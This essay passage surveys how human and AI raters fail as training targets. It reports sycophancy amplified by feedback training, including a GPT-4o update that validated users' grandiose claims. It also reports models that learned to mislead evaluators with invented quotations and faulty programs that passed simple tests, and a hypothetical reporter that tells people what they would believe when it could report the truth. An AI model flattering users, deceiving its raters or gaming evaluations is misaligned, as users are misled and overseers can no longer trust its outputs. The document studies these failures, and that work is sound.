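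The outputs came from 2023 models, and the researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the errors. Better-trained raters with more time might do better. Still, Cecil and Freedman's more recent medical study suggests that the problem extends beyond crowd workers, because its readers accepted many statements in which experts later reported errors.

Raters may also reward replies that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, and show how training can amplify a small bias in the labels. Suppose the original assistant endorses false beliefs 30% of the time, and raters prefer a reply that endorses the belief over one that corrects it in 60% of comparisons. The score lead is again 0.41, so by the same formula, the assistant endorses false beliefs 39% of the time after training at a pressure of 1, and 76% at a pressure of 5.

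Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, sycophancy grows when replies that endorse the user's belief are overrepresented among high-scoring replies. If the original assistant almost never endorses false beliefs, training has little to amplify. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of endorsing replies. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would keep the rate at 30%. But applying the penalty only when the user is mistaken requires knowing when that is the case, and preference labels don't provide that information.

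*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it validated users' grandiose claims about themselves. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related effect in an experiment where more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating after it was trained on feedback. On a test called Marketplace, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with true statements). If satisfaction remained the target, an AI judge that predicted it accurately would reward the same behaviour.

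Preferences can be a poor target even when raters notice every error. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix people's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and don't record why someone preferred one thing to another. A person may choose a flattering reply but decide, after some thought, that they don't want an assistant that flatters. Under this objection, people would still set the target, but their considered judgment would count for more than their immediate choices.

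### Can training teach models to mislead their raters?

If raters reward what looks correct, a model may learn to make wrong answers look correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happened under ordinary training. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, with three minutes per answer and ten per program.

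Human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and training signal, while correctness barely changed. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41% to 47% of its answers before training and 65% to 70% after. The trained models invented supporting quotations and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

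People also supplied the correct answers to the story questions, with three to five working on each question without a time limit. The study therefore shows that hurried human evaluation failed when measured against careful human judgment.

A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the claim that ordinary training caused the failure. They inspected the code for the story task and found that training had cut each story to about 480 tokens, or word fragments, although the average story had about 5,000. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

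Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two reward models used on the story task. They gave both the assistant and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. The assistant's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, after staying near 50% in the original experiment. In another run, they kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning but again gave the assistant shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full story therefore made the large gain in accuracy possible, while the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

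Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information by design, because real evaluators often can't check a long source. Some rating work is like this, but the published paper presented the training as standard and did not mention the missing text. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. They also did not retrain the programming model, although the process had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions there too. They accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading people, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions. Wen and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, but weak evidence of how often it happens in well-built training.

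### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

A related problem arises even if nobody rewards persuasion. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a false image on the camera. The system's internal calculations would have to reflect the tampering to predict the video, so the developer trains a "reporter" to answer questions from those calculations.

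The reporter could learn either of two methods. A direct translator converts the system's information about the diamond into an answer people can understand. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. If the thief has fooled the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

On easy cases, where people label everything correctly, the simulator and the translator give identical answers, so the training data can't separate them. When people make labelling mistakes, the simulator scores higher. If people mislabel 30 of 1,000 training questions, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 970. The imitator in the earlier example beat the perfect judge for the same reason.

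Simulating human judgment, like imitating it, is a fault only in a judge meant to find errors people miss, not in one meant to predict their preferences.

Correct answers to questions that fool most people would help rule out the simulator. But a reporter trained on them might learn to predict a better-informed person, and would then fail wherever that person is fooled. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, since a simulator needs only the video. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any account that fits the video, so its answers would vary without reporting what happened.

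These are thought experiments about what training could produce, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. They show why replacing human raters with a judge trained on those raters' labels may leave the original problem in place, though they don't show that current judges are human simulators.

### Principles and rubrics

People can write the standard and leave a model to apply it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) introduced this approach in its current form. For harmful requests, a language model compared replies using written principles, and its choices replaced human preference labels in training. People still labelled replies for helpfulness.

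Rubrics apply the same idea to particular tasks. The rubric in *FrontierFinance* brought an AI judge's grades much closer to those of experts. A written standard can also keep a requirement in the evaluation that people overlook when they compare two outputs quickly, such as whether the slides in *ReFigBench* are editable.

Preference labels are a poor source of such standards. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that one label may rest on several unrelated or conflicting reasons. If a rater chooses a reply that is shorter and better sourced, the label fits "be brief" as well as "cite sources". The paper also distinguishes general principles, which people adopt anticipating problems, from contextual ones, which they form through experience with a model. Writers who rely only on general principles will miss faults that appear in use.

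People still write, justify and revise the principles, but they may not notice when an AI judge misapplies them. The judge may interpret "be respectful" more narrowly than the writers intended, and training an assistant on the judge's verdicts does not reward it for doing well on anything the rubric omits. The writers can catch these problems only if they regularly label some cases themselves and compare their labels with the judge's.

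### A human core that models extend

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference comparisons and worked in two stages. People verified a core set of labels, and models extended it.

1. People checked some of the labels under a strict protocol. Language models labelled many more, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the language models' labels, tested it on the human ones and selected new comparisons that resembled its mistakes. After eight rounds they had about a million comparisons.
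2. Models processed the rest without human annotation. If the reward model agreed with a comparison's existing label, the label could stay. If it disagreed, language models decided, again with human-checked examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, provided another filter.

The process kept 26 million comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model tested, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

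Liu and colleagues also tested how much people contributed in a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The human contribution depended on what annotators could see and use. Their work added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two replies, 1.1 when they also had guidelines and a description of what the user wanted, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, but on a different set of comparisons each time. Reward models trained on those sets before the annotators worked on them already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not reflect their work.

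These results support both sides. Human checking helped most, but quick human preferences added little. The annotators were responsible for every final decision, but they used AI assistants, so the core set is not fully independent of models.

The main hidden risk is in the second stage. If an existing label and the reward model both favour a confident wrong answer, the label can pass without human review. The human-checked set would expose the mistake only if it contained similar cases. By checking a fresh random sample of the labels that passed automatically, people could find mistakes that the selection process doesn't test for.

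### Norms in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the target should instead be a set of standards suited to the AI system's social role, negotiated and agreed on by everyone with a stake in the system. A pupil may prefer a tutor that gives the answer at once, even though pupils, parents and teachers all agree that a good tutor lets the pupil try first. The pupil's preference label would then reward bad tutoring. Systems with different roles could follow different standards.

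This proposal gives people more authority than preference labelling does, because they set the standard. They would also need to revise it and hear complaints about how a judge applies it. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present a research agenda and don't claim to have settled how such negotiations should work.

Agreement can also produce a bad standard. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that parties who hold harmful values may negotiate a standard that endorses them. It proposes minimum requirements that no negotiation can override. These would block some harmful agreements, but somebody has to choose the requirements, and people will dispute that choice as well.

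A less visible failure can occur when people agree on a word but mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found conflicting definitions of truthfulness, even though everyone might accept that an assistant must be truthful. An AI judge that enforced this norm would have to adopt one definition. It could apply that definition with perfect consistency, and people who meant something else would discover the difference only by examining its decisions.
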